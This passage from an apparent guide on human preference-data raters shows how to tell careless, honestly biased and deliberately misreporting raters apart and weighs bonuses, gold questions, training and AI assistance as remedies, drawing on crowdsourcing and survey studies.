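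Xu and Jurgens likewise point out that a majority vote can go against the real experts when there are few of them. Losing those experts is worse than outvoting them, because it leaves the developer with no record of the disagreement.

When a task asks for opinions, raters removed for low agreement may not be wrong. On a project like Community Alignment, a rater who wants secular replies to grief may work mostly alongside people who want religious ones, and her low agreement then reflects a view the project exists to collect. Even if the developer keeps her ratings, training may lose what she contributed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed, even when trained on every individual rating.

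Removing raters who disagree with the others also affects those who remain. If they know they can lose their jobs for dissenting, they may start to guess what the others will choose, which is deliberate misreporting when the task is to give their own opinion. The rule would then raise measured agreement by making honest raters dishonest.

Gold questions with a correct answer key would reverse the verdict on the panel of ten, because only the three dissenters would answer them all correctly.

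## Deciding the cause and testing for intent

A developer may have gold scores, attention-check results, reading times and agreement figures for the same batch of ratings. None of these identifies a cause by itself, but together they can narrow down the possible causes if the developer rules them out in a sensible order.

### The order of diagnosis

1. Check the answer key, the instructions and the interface.
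2. Look for random error.
3. Find out what the remaining errors follow, such as length or topic.
4. Only then ask whether the rater intended them.

The key, instructions and interface are checked first because a fault in them can produce the same errors as any other cause. If the rating software swaps left and right every time, a careful rater gets every comparison wrong and looks like a saboteur. If it swaps them on a random fifth of comparisons, her record looks like rater A's, and if it does so only on medical questions, her record looks like rater C's. Such a fault is easy to find, since a staff member can submit a few known answers through the raters' page and check what the software stores, and finding it may clear many people at once.

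Ghafouri and colleagues likewise recommend fixing the questions when raters disagree because they read a criterion differently. Repeating questions won't reveal these differences, because each rater applies the same reading each time. The developer can find them by asking raters to explain the criteria in their own words. With enough data, the developer can also test whether groups of raters who otherwise answer alike differ on particular items.

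Random error comes next because it blurs any pattern in the other errors. Rater A's case may end here, because no errors remain once the developer discards the comparisons she didn't read.

For a whole dataset, Ba and colleagues propose a "spammer index", which splits the variation in answers into three parts:

Spammer index = worker variance / (worker variance + task variance + worker-by-task variance)

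Worker variance is high when the answers depend on who is rating, for example when some people always click on the left. Task variance comes from differences between the items, and worker-by-task variance comes from particular people reacting differently to particular items. B and C respond to what is on the page, so their errors don't raise the index. The index describes the dataset, not any one person, and Ba and colleagues use separate measures to find individual guessers.

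Inconsistent raters can still lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some verdicts would change whenever a panel lost members, but these raters' inconsistency also leaned one way. A developer should check which way inconsistent ratings lean before treating them as noise.

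The developer can sort the comparisons by two features at once to find out what systematic errors depend on. The table shows this sorting for raters B and C.

| | Longer response is better | Shorter response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Not medical | 640 comparisons: both right | 160 comparisons: B wrong, C right |
| Medical | 160 comparisons: B right, C wrong | 40 comparisons: both wrong |

B and C are both right on the group of 640 and both wrong on the group of 40, so the developer can tell them apart only on the two groups of 160. The developer should confirm any pattern on new comparisons, because testing 20 unrelated features, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

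Testing for intent comes last because ratings alone can't show it. The developer has to gather other evidence about a particular person, who may lose her income if the conclusion is wrong.

### The below-chance test

Psychologists who assess memory loss also have to tell dishonesty from genuine failure, because some people fake memory loss to win compensation or avoid a trial. In one test, they show the person a series of pictures, then pair each with a new one and ask which the person saw before.

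Someone with no memory of the pictures has to guess, and gets about 10 out of 20 right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways to guess on 20 questions, and 6,196 of them contain four or fewer right answers, so

P(4 or fewer right by guessing) = 6,196 / 1,048,576 = 0.6%

A score that low suggests the person recognised the right pictures and avoided them. The test misses people who feign more cautiously. Someone who remembers every picture but deliberately gets eight wrong scores 12 out of 20, which is a common score for someone who is guessing.

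The reasoning works because the tester can randomly choose which picture of each pair to show first. Nothing about the pictures then leads an honest person to the wrong one, so only someone who knows the right answers can score very low.

Comparisons of AI responses are different, because an honest rater can get every answer wrong by relying on some feature of the text. On 20 comparisons where the shorter response is better, rater B picks the longer one every time. A guesser would get all 20 wrong about once in a million attempts, but B doesn't know the right answers and so isn't deliberately avoiding them. A rater who reads the scale backwards, thinking the lowest grade means the first response is much worse when it means much better, also scores 0 out of 20.

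A very low score therefore rules out guessing but not honest error. The developer can exclude some honest errors by choosing the questions carefully. If the better response is the longer one in half the questions, a preference for length can't produce a score near zero. A few comparisons between a sensible answer and nonsense would expose a reversed scale. C would get these comparisons right and still miss all 20 medical questions, which leaves a misread medical guideline and deliberate misreporting as the main explanations.

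The developer also has to pick the topic in advance. C gets about 16 right in a random set of 20, so the developer will find nothing unless they test medicine separately. If they test ten topics with 20 questions each, someone who guesses every answer has a 5.8 per cent chance of scoring four or fewer on at least one topic.

### Changing the conditions

A developer can learn more by changing something that matters to one kind of rater and not to the others.

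| Change | Rater A (guesses on 40%) | Rater B (favours length) | Rater C (reverses medical answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for each correct answer | Fewer guesses | No change | Truthful if the bonus outweighs what she gains by misreporting |
| Ask for reasons | Vague reasons, or more careful reading | Praise for detail and completeness | False medical claims, or truthful ratings |
| Lengthen the better response without improving it | No change | Switches to the better response | No change |
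| Remove the rater's influence on the trained model | No improvement, perhaps less effort | No change | Truthful on medical questions, if she believes the change is real |

An editor can vary length while holding quality fixed by taking a comparison where the shorter response is much better and padding the shorter response, without adding information, until it becomes the longer one. B then changes his choice although the content is the same. Padding makes a response slightly worse, which might change a careful rater's mind on a close call, so the developer should use pairs with a wide gap in quality. This test shows that B follows length, but not that he believes longer answers are better, because a liar who pretended to favour them would switch too.

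Reasons are more useful for testing C. To defend her medical ratings, she has to invent a fault in the better answer or endorse a false claim in the worse one, and a doctor can check what she writes. A sincere rater who thought she was marking dangerous responses for removal would probably say so, which would expose the misunderstanding. Some raters will read more carefully than usual if they know they will have to explain their ratings, so the developer can ask for reasons without warning, after the rater has submitted the rating.

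The developer can remove a rater's influence by collecting a set of ratings that will not train any model and telling the raters so. The statement has to be true, or raters will stop believing such statements. If C's aim is to change the model, she gains nothing by misreporting on this set, so she might go from 0 right out of 20 medical questions to 20. A rater who had misread the guideline would still get none right. But a rater who misreports out of spite or for amusement may continue, because she wasn't doing it to change the model.

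Any of these changes can affect honest raters too, so the developer should make the same change for a random group of other raters, use new comparisons of similar difficulty, and write down beforehand what result each cause would produce.

### Paying for correct answers

Researchers have best studied how to separate insincere answers from sincere mistakes in political surveys. In the United States, supporters of the president's party tend to report a healthier economy than opponents do, even when an official figure exists. Either the two sides believe different things, or some people give the answer that makes their party look good.

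Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this in national surveys in 2004 and 2008. Each survey asked five factual questions, on matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A random group of respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second. Time limits made it harder to look the answers up. For people who identified with or leaned towards a party, they measured

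Partisan bias = % of answers that err in favour of the person's party − % that err against it

| | Unpaid | Paid for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in favour of own party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Errors against own party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Partisan bias | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

Payment removed almost half the bias. In the 2008 survey, a third group received no money, only a message that accurate answers were really important to the research. Its bias was 3.4 points, about the same as the paid group's 3.8 and well below the 9.9 of the group that received neither.

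The change was concentrated among people who knew a lot about politics. They were more biased than less informed people only when they had no incentive. This fits the idea that they had been withholding what they knew, since people can only withhold facts they know.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, obtained similar results by measuring the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Malka and Adelman give details of both studies in *Expressive Survey Responding*. In Bullock and colleagues' first experiment, the gap fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent of the answer scale when correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. An appeal for accuracy had no significant effect this time. In the second experiment, paying for correct answers reduced the gap from 14.5 to 5.8 per cent, and paying for "don't know" as well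 reduced it to 2.8 per cent.

These results don't show how many people were lying. Prior and colleagues point out that a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume that it is high because a Republican is president. Payment could make her distrust that shortcut and think harder, in which case her earlier answer was careless or mistaken, not dishonest. Payment also improves rater A's work, so a developer who sees errors fall after paying for accuracy can't conclude that the rater had been lying.

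The "don't know" result has a similar problem. Nearly half the answers in that group were "don't know", and Bullock and colleagues scored each one at the middle of the scale. If a random half of the paid answers moved to the middle, that scoring alone would shrink a gap of 5.8 to 2.9, which is almost exactly what they found. The result does show that many people would admit ignorance for money. Those people had been hiding that they didn't know the answer, which is different from hiding an answer they knew.

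Malka and Adelman call the evidence of insincerity on divisive political questions "limited and ambiguous". They note that the gaps were small to begin with, and that the surveys mostly avoided the facts the parties argue about most. They also distinguish expressing an identity from lying, since a person may adopt a belief because it suits her side and still hold it sincerely.

They add that payment failed to reduce bias when the 2008 questions mentioned President Bush. In Prior and colleagues' own analysis, mentioning Bush cut the effect of the incentives by about half. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between questions with and without the mention. The experiment was too small to establish whether a political reminder stops incentives from working.

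Several studies of more heated questions support Malka and Adelman's caution. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, used several methods to discourage insincere answers about political rumours, such as the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, and concluded that such answers were not widespread. In Fahey (2022), encouraging Republicans and independents to think about accuracy did not reduce their endorsement of mistaken partisan claims. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes a newer study suggesting that partisan gaps in views of the economy after the 2024 election may be sincere.

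When an incentive doesn't change people's responses, they may be sincere, or the incentive may be too weak. Someone who enjoys defending her party may value that more than $2, and C may value her effect on the model more than any bonus the developer offers.

The developer should look at more than accuracy, because accuracy may not change much when people answer more sincerely. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* asked people in the United States and Israel whether political statements were facts or opinions, and used preliminary questions to reduce insincere answers. It estimates that insincerity had inflated the differences between political opponents by 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel. Accuracy did not improve significantly when insincerity fell, because some people had knowingly given wrong answers to send a partisan message, while others had given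 right answers for the same reason.

### Using payment to test a rater

To test raters with a bonus, a developer needs gold questions, because the bonus has to depend on a known answer. But this rewards raters for agreeing with the key. If B suspects that the developer dislikes long answers, he may start choosing shorter ones for the money while still believing longer ones are better. His score would rise as if he had stopped lying, although he had been honest before. On a project that asks for personal opinions, such a bonus would pay raters to misreport.

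The survey experiments also compared groups, and a developer who suspects one person needs much more data from that person. C's change would be obvious if she went from 0 to 20 right out of 20. But suppose a rater gets 80 per cent of questions right without the bonus and 90 per cent with it. With 20 questions in each condition, the expected gain is two correct answers, and chance typically moves the difference by about that much. The developer would need about 100 questions in each condition for the expected gain to be twice the typical chance variation.

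### How often a test accuses honest raters

If few raters misreport, even a fairly accurate test of intent will flag mostly honest people. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 raters misreport, and that a test flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 16 raters correctly and 49 wrongly.

1. There are 20 raters who misreport, and the test flags 16 of them.
2. There are 980 who don't, and the test flags 49 of them.
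3. The test flags 65 people in all, and 16 of those 65 are guilty, or 25 per cent.

Three-quarters of the people under suspicion would not have misreported deliberately, though some may have been careless or mistaken. This share depends heavily on how common deliberate misreporting is.

| Share of raters who misreport | Guilty raters flagged, per 1,000 | Others flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flagged raters who are guilty |
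|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

These rates are invented, and the 80 and 5 per cent would be hard to measure because the developer would need a group of raters known to be lying. The developer could ask volunteers to lie, but they might do it less skilfully than someone with a real stake.

The calculation is another reason to test for intent last. If the earlier steps remove people whose errors come from a bad key, guessing or a preference for long answers, a larger share of those who remain may be dishonest. If that share reached 10 per cent, a positive result would be right about two times in three instead of one in four.

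A second test also helps, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If the developer gives the 65 flagged raters another test with the same error rates, it should flag about 13 of the 16 guilty raters and two or three of the 49 innocent ones. About 84 per cent of those who fail both tests would then be guilty. But if all 49 innocent raters failed the first test because they had misread the same guideline, and the second test relies on that guideline too, all 49 may fail again. Only about 21 per cent of those who failed both would then be guilty. Two sets of medical gold questions would have this weakness, which the developer could avoid by replacing one set with a written explanation of the guideline.

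### What to establish before dismissing a rater

The developer can stop using C's medical ratings as soon as several independent doctors confirm that they are wrong, because they are wrong whatever she intended. Dismissing her for dishonesty requires evidence of what she knew and what she was trying to do. Before taking that step, the developer should be able to establish that:

- reviewers who haven't seen C's ratings reach the same answers as the key, and the software stored her choices correctly;
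- C can explain the scale and the medical guideline correctly, and could do so when she made the ratings;
- she gives the right answers to similar medical questions under other conditions, such as when her ratings won't train a model;
- the pattern appears again in new comparisons, chosen after the developer first suspected it;
- she has seen the evidence and had a chance to explain it.

The timing in the second point matters because C may have learned the guideline only after someone questioned her ratings. If so, her earlier ratings could have been honest errors, and any improvement would show that she had corrected them.

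Showing C the evidence could teach other raters how to avoid detection. A developer can limit that risk by showing her a sample of the disputed ratings without revealing which gold questions remain in use. Asking her to explain those ratings is often the easiest way to test an innocent explanation. If she says she was marking dangerous responses for removal, the developer can check whether the guideline allows that reading and whether other raters understood it the same way.

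A motive, such as a payment from a company that would benefit from the misreporting, strengthens the case for dishonesty but doesn't replace the other evidence, because many honest raters also have opinions or interests that a particular model could serve. The lack of a known motive doesn't clear a rater either, since she may be acting out of spite or hiding what she stands to gain.

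## Remedies for low effort and honest error

If the diagnosis points to rater A or rater B, that rater is worth keeping, because A judges comparisons well when she reads them and B always reads them. But a remedy that improves one of them does almost nothing for the other.

### What a bonus has to beat

Rater A decides how many comparisons to read, and the developer can't see how many she reads. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. The usual remedy is to tie part of her pay to something the developer can see, such as her score on gold questions.

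The bonus has to be worth more to A than the time she saves by guessing:

bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing without it) > cost of care

The test of 20 gold questions fails anyone who gets four or more wrong. As she works now, A has a 41.1 per cent chance of passing. Even careful people slip, but if care made her right on 95 per cent of comparisons, her chance would rise to 98.4 per cent. If the extra reading takes time that she values at $5, the bonus for passing must exceed $5 / (0.984 − 0.411), or about $8.73, to make the care worthwhile for her.

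At exactly $8.73, A does equally well whether she works carefully or keeps guessing. Careful work earns her $8.59 on average, which leaves $3.59 after subtracting $5 for her time. Guessing earns her $3.59 on average, with nothing to subtract.

The developer can offer a smaller bonus if the test better separates careful work from careless work. If the developer fails anyone with three or more wrong answers out of 20, the smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile drops to about $6.96, although more of the careful raters then fail by bad luck. With 100 gold questions and a limit of ten mistakes, it drops to about $5.09, close to the rater's cost of taking care.

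The bonus required also depends on how likely A thinks the developer is to pay it. If she thinks there is an even chance that the developer will find an excuse not to pay, the bonus has to double from $8.73 to $17.46.

Sometimes no bonus is large enough to encourage careful reading. Suppose A hands her unread comparisons to a chatbot, as in the earlier example, and so reaches 96 per cent accuracy. She passes the test 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if she did the reading herself. Reading carefully would not improve her chances, so a larger bonus only gives her more reason to use the chatbot. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes monitoring and payment rules for people who label data with an AI model's help.

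### Why raters settle just above the cut-off

The calculation so far gives A two choices, but she can read any share of the comparisons. Suppose the $5 cost is spread evenly, so that each percentage point of accuracy above 80 costs her 33 cents. With the $8.73 bonus, she does best by aiming for about 89.5 per cent accuracy. She then passes about 85 per cent of the time and keeps $4.24 on average, more than the $3.59 she would keep at 95 per cent accuracy.

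Adding more gold questions doesn't solve this. If the developer holds the cut-off at 85 per cent correct and the bonus at $8.73, A's best choice is 89.6 per cent accuracy with 100 gold questions, 87.3 per cent with 1,000 and 85.9 per cent with 10,000. A longer test measures her accuracy more exactly, so she needs a smaller margin above the cut-off.

In their later paper, on gold questions, Liu and colleagues describe this as the rater "shrinking" her effort towards the cut-off, and they prove that it happens under fairly general conditions. The bonus gives a rater the strongest incentive when her accuracy is near the cut-off, because one more right answer is then most likely to change whether she passes. Well above the cut-off, another point of accuracy hardly alters her chance of passing but still takes time. She stops adding effort once the expected gain from the bonus no longer justifies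 it. As the number of gold questions, n, grows, her margin above the cut-off shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n).

A developer who wants 95 per cent accuracy from A therefore has to set the cut-off only a little below 95 per cent, so some careful work will fail by chance. If A's effort were fixed, the chance of this would shrink exponentially as the developer added questions. Because A adjusts her effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions.

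### Pass-or-fail bonuses and proportional pay

The risk of an unlucky failure costs the developer money as well. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk, so a rater values a gamble on a bonus at less than its average payout. The developer has to pay extra to make up the difference. They measure how far this leaves the developer short of the ideal, in which the developer could see the rater's effort directly and pay for exactly that. For large n, they prove that

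shortfall with a pass-or-fail bonus is proportional to 1 / √(I × n × log n)

shortfall with linear pay is proportional to 1 / (I × n)

*Linear pay* rises at a constant rate with the share of checks the rater passes. The Fisher information, *I*, measures how much one check reveals about her effort.

If the developer increases the number of checks from 100 to 10,000, the shortfall shrinks to about a fourteenth of its size under a pass-or-fail bonus and to a hundredth under linear pay. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1 / (I × n), so linear pay has the best possible rate.

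Earlier work that they cite favoured pass-or-fail bonuses, for which the shortfall shrinks exponentially. But it assumed that workers choose from a few effort levels, such as careful or careless, so a developer only has to tell those levels apart. If raters can reduce their effort by as little as half a per cent, the developer has to detect a difference that small.

The quality of the checks matters too. If θ is the share of comparisons that a rater treats carefully, she passes a check with probability (1 + cθ) / 2, where c runs from 0 for a useless check to 1 for a perfect one. Then

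I = c² / (1 − c²θ²)

For a gold question, c is 1 if all careful people give the same answer and 0.2 if they split 60 to 40. At a target of θ = 0.9, a question with a 60–40 split carries about 1/127 as much information as a unanimous one, so linear pay would need about 127 times as many of them to reach the same shortfall.

Linear pay would give A a fixed sum plus a little over $1.67 for each of the 20 gold questions she gets right. Each extra percentage point of accuracy, up to 95 per cent, would then earn her slightly more than the 33 cents it costs her, and no cut-off would give her a reason to stop at a lower accuracy. If A were indifferent to risk, this rule would work as well as observing her effort directly, even with a single gold question, because only her average pay would matter to her.

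Linear pay has drawbacks that don't appear in the formulas. At her present 80 per cent, A would already collect about $26.67 for right answers she gives anyway. The developer would have to take that out of her fixed pay, which a minimum wage or an existing contract may not allow. Liu and colleagues add that linear pay gives the developer less control than a pass-or-fail standard, which keeps the rater's choice close to the standard. Under linear pay, her choice depends on how much she minds the effort, which the developer has to guess.

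The theorems also describe how fast the shortfall shrinks when there are many checks, but they don't show which scheme is better with only 20 checks. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that the shortfall shrank faster with linear pay, but they had to assume how raters value money and effort.

### Bonuses without an answer key

Gold questions are expensive, and on close calls, a rater's agreement with an expert is weak evidence that the rater was careful. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, a developer would need 100 to 500 expert checks to judge one rater reliably. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, experts would need to check a few hundred of them every week.

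One proposal is to pay raters for giving consistent answers when they see the same comparison again. No expert has to decide which answer is right, and raters with unusual tastes aren't penalized, because the developer compares each rater's answers only with her own earlier ones.

The weakness is the assumption that careless raters guess at random. Rater A contradicts herself because she does guess at random. If she learned that the bonus depended on repeats, she could choose the longer response whenever she didn't want to read, and be perfectly consistent on those comparisons with no extra effort. Shuffling left and right exposes a rater who always clicks on the same side, but not one who follows a rule about length. A bonus for self-consistency could therefore turn A's random errors, which pooling reduces, into systematic errors like B's. Liu and colleagues' main simulations also assume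 that a fully careful rater contradicts herself on only 1 per cent of repeats, which seems optimistic for close calls, though they report a similar pattern under other assumptions.

### What bonuses and feedback did in experiments

Whether real workers respond to money depends partly on the task. Hettiachchi and colleagues review early crowdsourcing studies, mostly using easy tasks, in which higher pay didn't improve quality. It did in later studies, which used tasks where extra time produces better work. Comparing two long responses looks more like the tasks in the later studies. One study they cite found that pay changed little for the most and least engaged workers and helped those in between.

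Liu and colleagues' experiment with 90 raters on Prolific can't show what effect bonuses have, because it offered all of them the same bonus and had no group without one for comparison.

Hettiachchi and colleagues did run such comparisons, with workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the area the two covered together, counted a missed face as zero, and averaged over all the faces. They also tested *visible gold*, gold questions that show workers the correct answer and their own score as soon as they submit.

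| Arrangement | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard pay, no feedback | 73.7 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Small fixed fee, then a bonus for each face boxed correctly | 59.5 |
| Visible gold, with warnings for poor work | 75.5 |
| Visible gold, with a bonus for good work | 74.7 |
| Visible gold, with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Paying more for photographs with more faces lowered quality. Promising a bonus afterwards also lowered it, and produced the worst quality of the arrangements in the table. For a photograph with 14 faces, a worker was guaranteed 4 cents and promised a bonus of 52 cents. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers didn't trust the promise enough to do the extra work. That fits the bonus condition, in which a payment is worth less to a rater if she doubts she will receive it.

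Visible gold helped a little by itself, and it made no significant difference whether the developer backed it with a warning or a bonus. The largest gain came from the last version, which kept each worker's score on screen, paid bonuses by performance tier, and blocked anyone who had a low average and failed three visible gold questions in a row. That version changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Some of the gain may come from poor workers leaving, since many left early in every version with visible gold.

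The timing of the tests mattered too. When workers met visible gold only at the start, their accuracy declined over time, much as it did with no gold at all. Their accuracy held steady when the tests continued. An entrance exam wouldn't catch A, who can do the task and would read carefully for an hour to get the job. A test she can't anticipate is a better screen, and repeating it helps. She passes one set of 20 gold questions 41 per cent of the time, but three sets in a row only 7 per cent of the time. A careful rater passes all three about 95 per cent of the time.

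This evidence is from 2021 and concerns drawing boxes, a task with one right answer. On comparisons that depend on raters' own taste, showing raters the gold answers would teach them which answers the developer wants.

### When the employer makes care too expensive

A bonus has to outweigh the effort of rating carefully, and the rater doesn't control all of that effort. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, argues that working conditions in the United States prevent data workers from doing the job well. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews.

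More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median paid time was 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for that time. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

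A union that organises these workers has an interest in showing that their conditions are bad, and 160 people can't represent the whole workforce. The workers also judged for themselves whether they had enough time, but they are well placed to know whether they finish reading before time runs out.

bianet, a Turkish news site, gives a more detailed account from a contractor it calls Victoria. The client on her project sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. The project's workforce also tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Hers is one anonymous account, but it describes an arrangement under which a rater loses money by reading carefully.

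The 600-word comparison in the worked example on reading times takes 187.5 seconds to read and answer at an ordinary speed. If the vendor pays for only 120 seconds, a rater who reads everything loses pay for 67.5 seconds per comparison. At $15 an hour, that is 28 cents each time, or $281 over 1,000 comparisons. If the only reward for care is a bonus on the 20-question test, that bonus would have to exceed $491, whereas paying for the missing time would cost the developer $281. If the vendor withholds pay for late work, as Victoria described, the careful rater also loses the task's 50 cents of pay.

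Before blaming raters, a developer can check whether the time limit is too short by asking a few of its own staff to do the work under the same limit. If they can't finish either, replacing the raters won't help, because the new ones will face the same problem. More time doesn't guarantee more care, since a rater may spend it on something else, so the developer still needs to check the work.

### Errors that more pay can't cure

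The bonus condition also explains why money doesn't help rater B. He already reads everything, so more effort wouldn't change his chance of passing, and no bonus, however large, would give him a reason to take more care. If anything, reading more closely would make him more certain to see which response is longer.

Rater B needs to know what he is getting wrong, and the easiest place to start is the guidelines. NVIDIA tells raters in its guidelines to use length only to break ties, and a rater with B's belief who read and understood that instruction would have to change how he rates. The developer can also ask him to explain in his own words what makes a response helpful. If his answer is mostly about detail and completeness, he either hasn't read the instructions or hasn't understood them.

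General guidelines may be too vague to help with a particular comparison. The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* also received AI-drafted notes on each comparison, including the type of task, how objectively it could be answered, the qualities the user probably wanted, and guidance on how to decide.

Training works best when raters get feedback on their own answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with known answers improved performance by 5 per cent across four kinds of task and cut the time taken by 40 per cent. B would probably learn most from comparisons in which the shorter response is better, with an explanation of why the extra text in the longer one added nothing.

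Raters can pick up a new bias from the training examples. If the shorter response wins every training comparison, B may conclude that the developer likes short answers. In a study of search relevance that Hettiachchi and colleagues cite, training worked best when the correct answers were spread evenly over the possible labels. That suggests training B on equal numbers of comparisons won by the longer response and by the shorter one.

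When a rater gets medical questions wrong because she doesn't know medicine, the developer needs a specialist, because training her can't supply years of medical knowledge. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which examines the choices annotation teams face, reports that every participant had to decide whom to use, such as experts, crowd workers or an AI model. A developer can choose differently for different items. In the invented batch, 200 of the 1,000 comparisons are medical, so doctors could rate those and ordinary raters could rate the other 800.

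Specialists are the wrong remedy when the task asks what ordinary users prefer, since the two groups may sincerely disagree.

### Smaller questions

Another approach is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones. A rater who has to choose between two long medical answers could first mark any false claims in each, then say whether each answers the user's question, then choose. B's method would not answer the first two questions. This might also help with mistakes that careful raters share because the material is too long to check, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A rater who can't check a 5,000-token passage in three minutes may be able to check whether one paragraph supports one sentence.

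The direct evidence is less encouraging. Hettiachchi and colleagues divided their photographs so that each worker handled at most three faces. When they used known answers to point out the faces, the score fell from 73.7 for undivided work to 67.5. When other workers pointed out the faces, the score was 71.7, not significantly different from undivided work. The average task time roughly tripled in both cases. When workers built on each other's boxes, the score fell to 55.6, perhaps because they thought they only had to approve the existing boxes.

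Those workers had trouble with the amount of work, not with knowing what a face looks like, so the result may not apply to B. It is still a good reason to test smaller questions on a few hundred comparisons before changing a whole project. Some judgements also depend on the whole response. A warning in the last paragraph may make up for risky advice in the first, and a rater who sees only the first can't know that.

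### Search engines and AI assistants

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides useful evidence on what tools add. It gave the same raters three similar sets of comparisons, with increasing amounts of help. The full protocol added search engines and AI models. It required raters to run a search on factual claims and to have an AI model run the program when they judged code, but it banned them from leaving the whole decision to an AI.

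The reported gains, however, are increases in a reward model's average benchmark score after training on the ratings, not in how often the raters were right. The score rose by 0.4 points without help, 1.1 with the notes and 3.2 with the full protocol. Before the test, the developers had trained models on the three sets of comparisons and found differences of up to 0.6 points, so the extra 0.7 points with the notes could largely reflect the choice of comparisons. The further 2.1 points with the full protocol are harder to explain that way.

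The protocol combined AI models with search engines and more detailed rules, so the test doesn't isolate what the AI contributed. The protocol's developers also ran the test themselves. In a separate comparison in the same paper, filtering the data with AI models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The comparison used models available by 2025, and stronger ones might do better alone.

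An AI assistant can help an honest rater only if she keeps judging for herself. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), people labelled social media posts, saw an AI model's suggestions and could then change their labels. They changed about 16 per cent of their labels, and their final labels still differed from the AI's about 52 per cent of the time. Most of those interviewed said they trusted the AI moderately and checked the disagreements.

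These participants clearly didn't just copy the AI. It is less clear that its suggestions improved their labels, because relevance was open to interpretation and had no agreed answer. Their situation also differed from that of a contractor doing a thousand comparisons under time pressure. The worker called Carol, who gradually went from checking her work with a chatbot to having it do all the work, shows how assistance can turn into low effort, though one anonymous account can't show how often this happens.

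An AI assistant may give false reassurance even to a rater who keeps her independence. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a quality-control method for mixed teams of people and AI models, warns that the two can share biases, so their agreement may not be independent evidence. Suppose a rater and an AI model are each right on 80 per cent of comparisons. If their errors are independent, they are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree. If both always pick the longer response, they always agree but are still right only 80 per cent of the time. An assistant like that would make Rater B more confident but no more accurate.

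A developer can reduce both risks by recording the rater's own choice before the assistant shows anything. On gold questions, the developer can then count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. A rater whose first choices become faster and more random over the months is probably waiting for the AI to decide. It may also help if the tool supplies evidence, such as a search result or a program's output, without a verdict on which response is better.

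### What the wrong remedy costs

Suppose the developer gives A and B the same remedy. A bonus that makes A read everything carefully raises her accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent but leaves B's at 80. A training session on length could raise B's accuracy to 95 per cent, but A would learn nothing from it. She already knows that longer isn't always better, and the few mistakes she makes when she reads are slips unrelated to length. The session would also take up time she could have spent reading.

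If the developer fires A, it loses a capable rater who might respond to a bonus or a fairer time limit. If it fires B, it loses someone who reads every word without supervision, which is harder to teach than a rule about length. B's replacement would also need training and might make the same error, since careful people often share mistakes.

For ratings already submitted, *Data Annotation as Measurement* describes the choice between removing every rating of a doubtful item and removing every rating by a doubtful person. Neither is right for A, because her timing record shows which individual ratings to drop.

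B's ratings are less useful than their accuracy suggests. He chose the longer response every time, so a program that counts words could have produced all 1,000 ratings. Even the 800 correct ones give the developer no information about quality beyond what the word counts provide. The developer should discard his ratings, train him, and have him rate the comparisons again.

If the evidence doesn't yet separate rater A from rater B, visible gold is a sensible first step, because it gives A a reason to read and shows B what he gets wrong. It also helps to tell them apart, because B should improve mainly on comparisons where the shorter response is better, while A should improve equally on all kinds of comparison. But the feedback would also show rater C which of her medical answers the developer can check.

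## Remedies for deliberate misreporting

Rater C already does the work that an accuracy bonus pays for, but she then reverses her answers on the 200 medical comparisons. If none of the gold questions are medical, these lies don't reduce her bonus.

Suppose four of the 20 gold questions are medical, and the developer pays the $8.73 bonus to anyone who gets fewer than four wrong. C loses the bonus if she lies on every medical comparison. If she lies on a random half of them instead, she gets all four medical gold questions wrong only one time in 16, so she collects the bonus 94 per cent of the time and still submits about 100 false ratings.

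Linear pay removes that loophole, because each gold question she gets wrong costs her about $1.67, or $6.68 for all four. But C will still lie if her *stake* is larger than the pay she would lose. Her stake is what she gains, apart from her pay for the task, if the trained model turns out a certain way. If a supplement company offers her $500 to make the model recommend its products, no ordinary bonus will be large enough to deter her.

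### Three motives for misreporting

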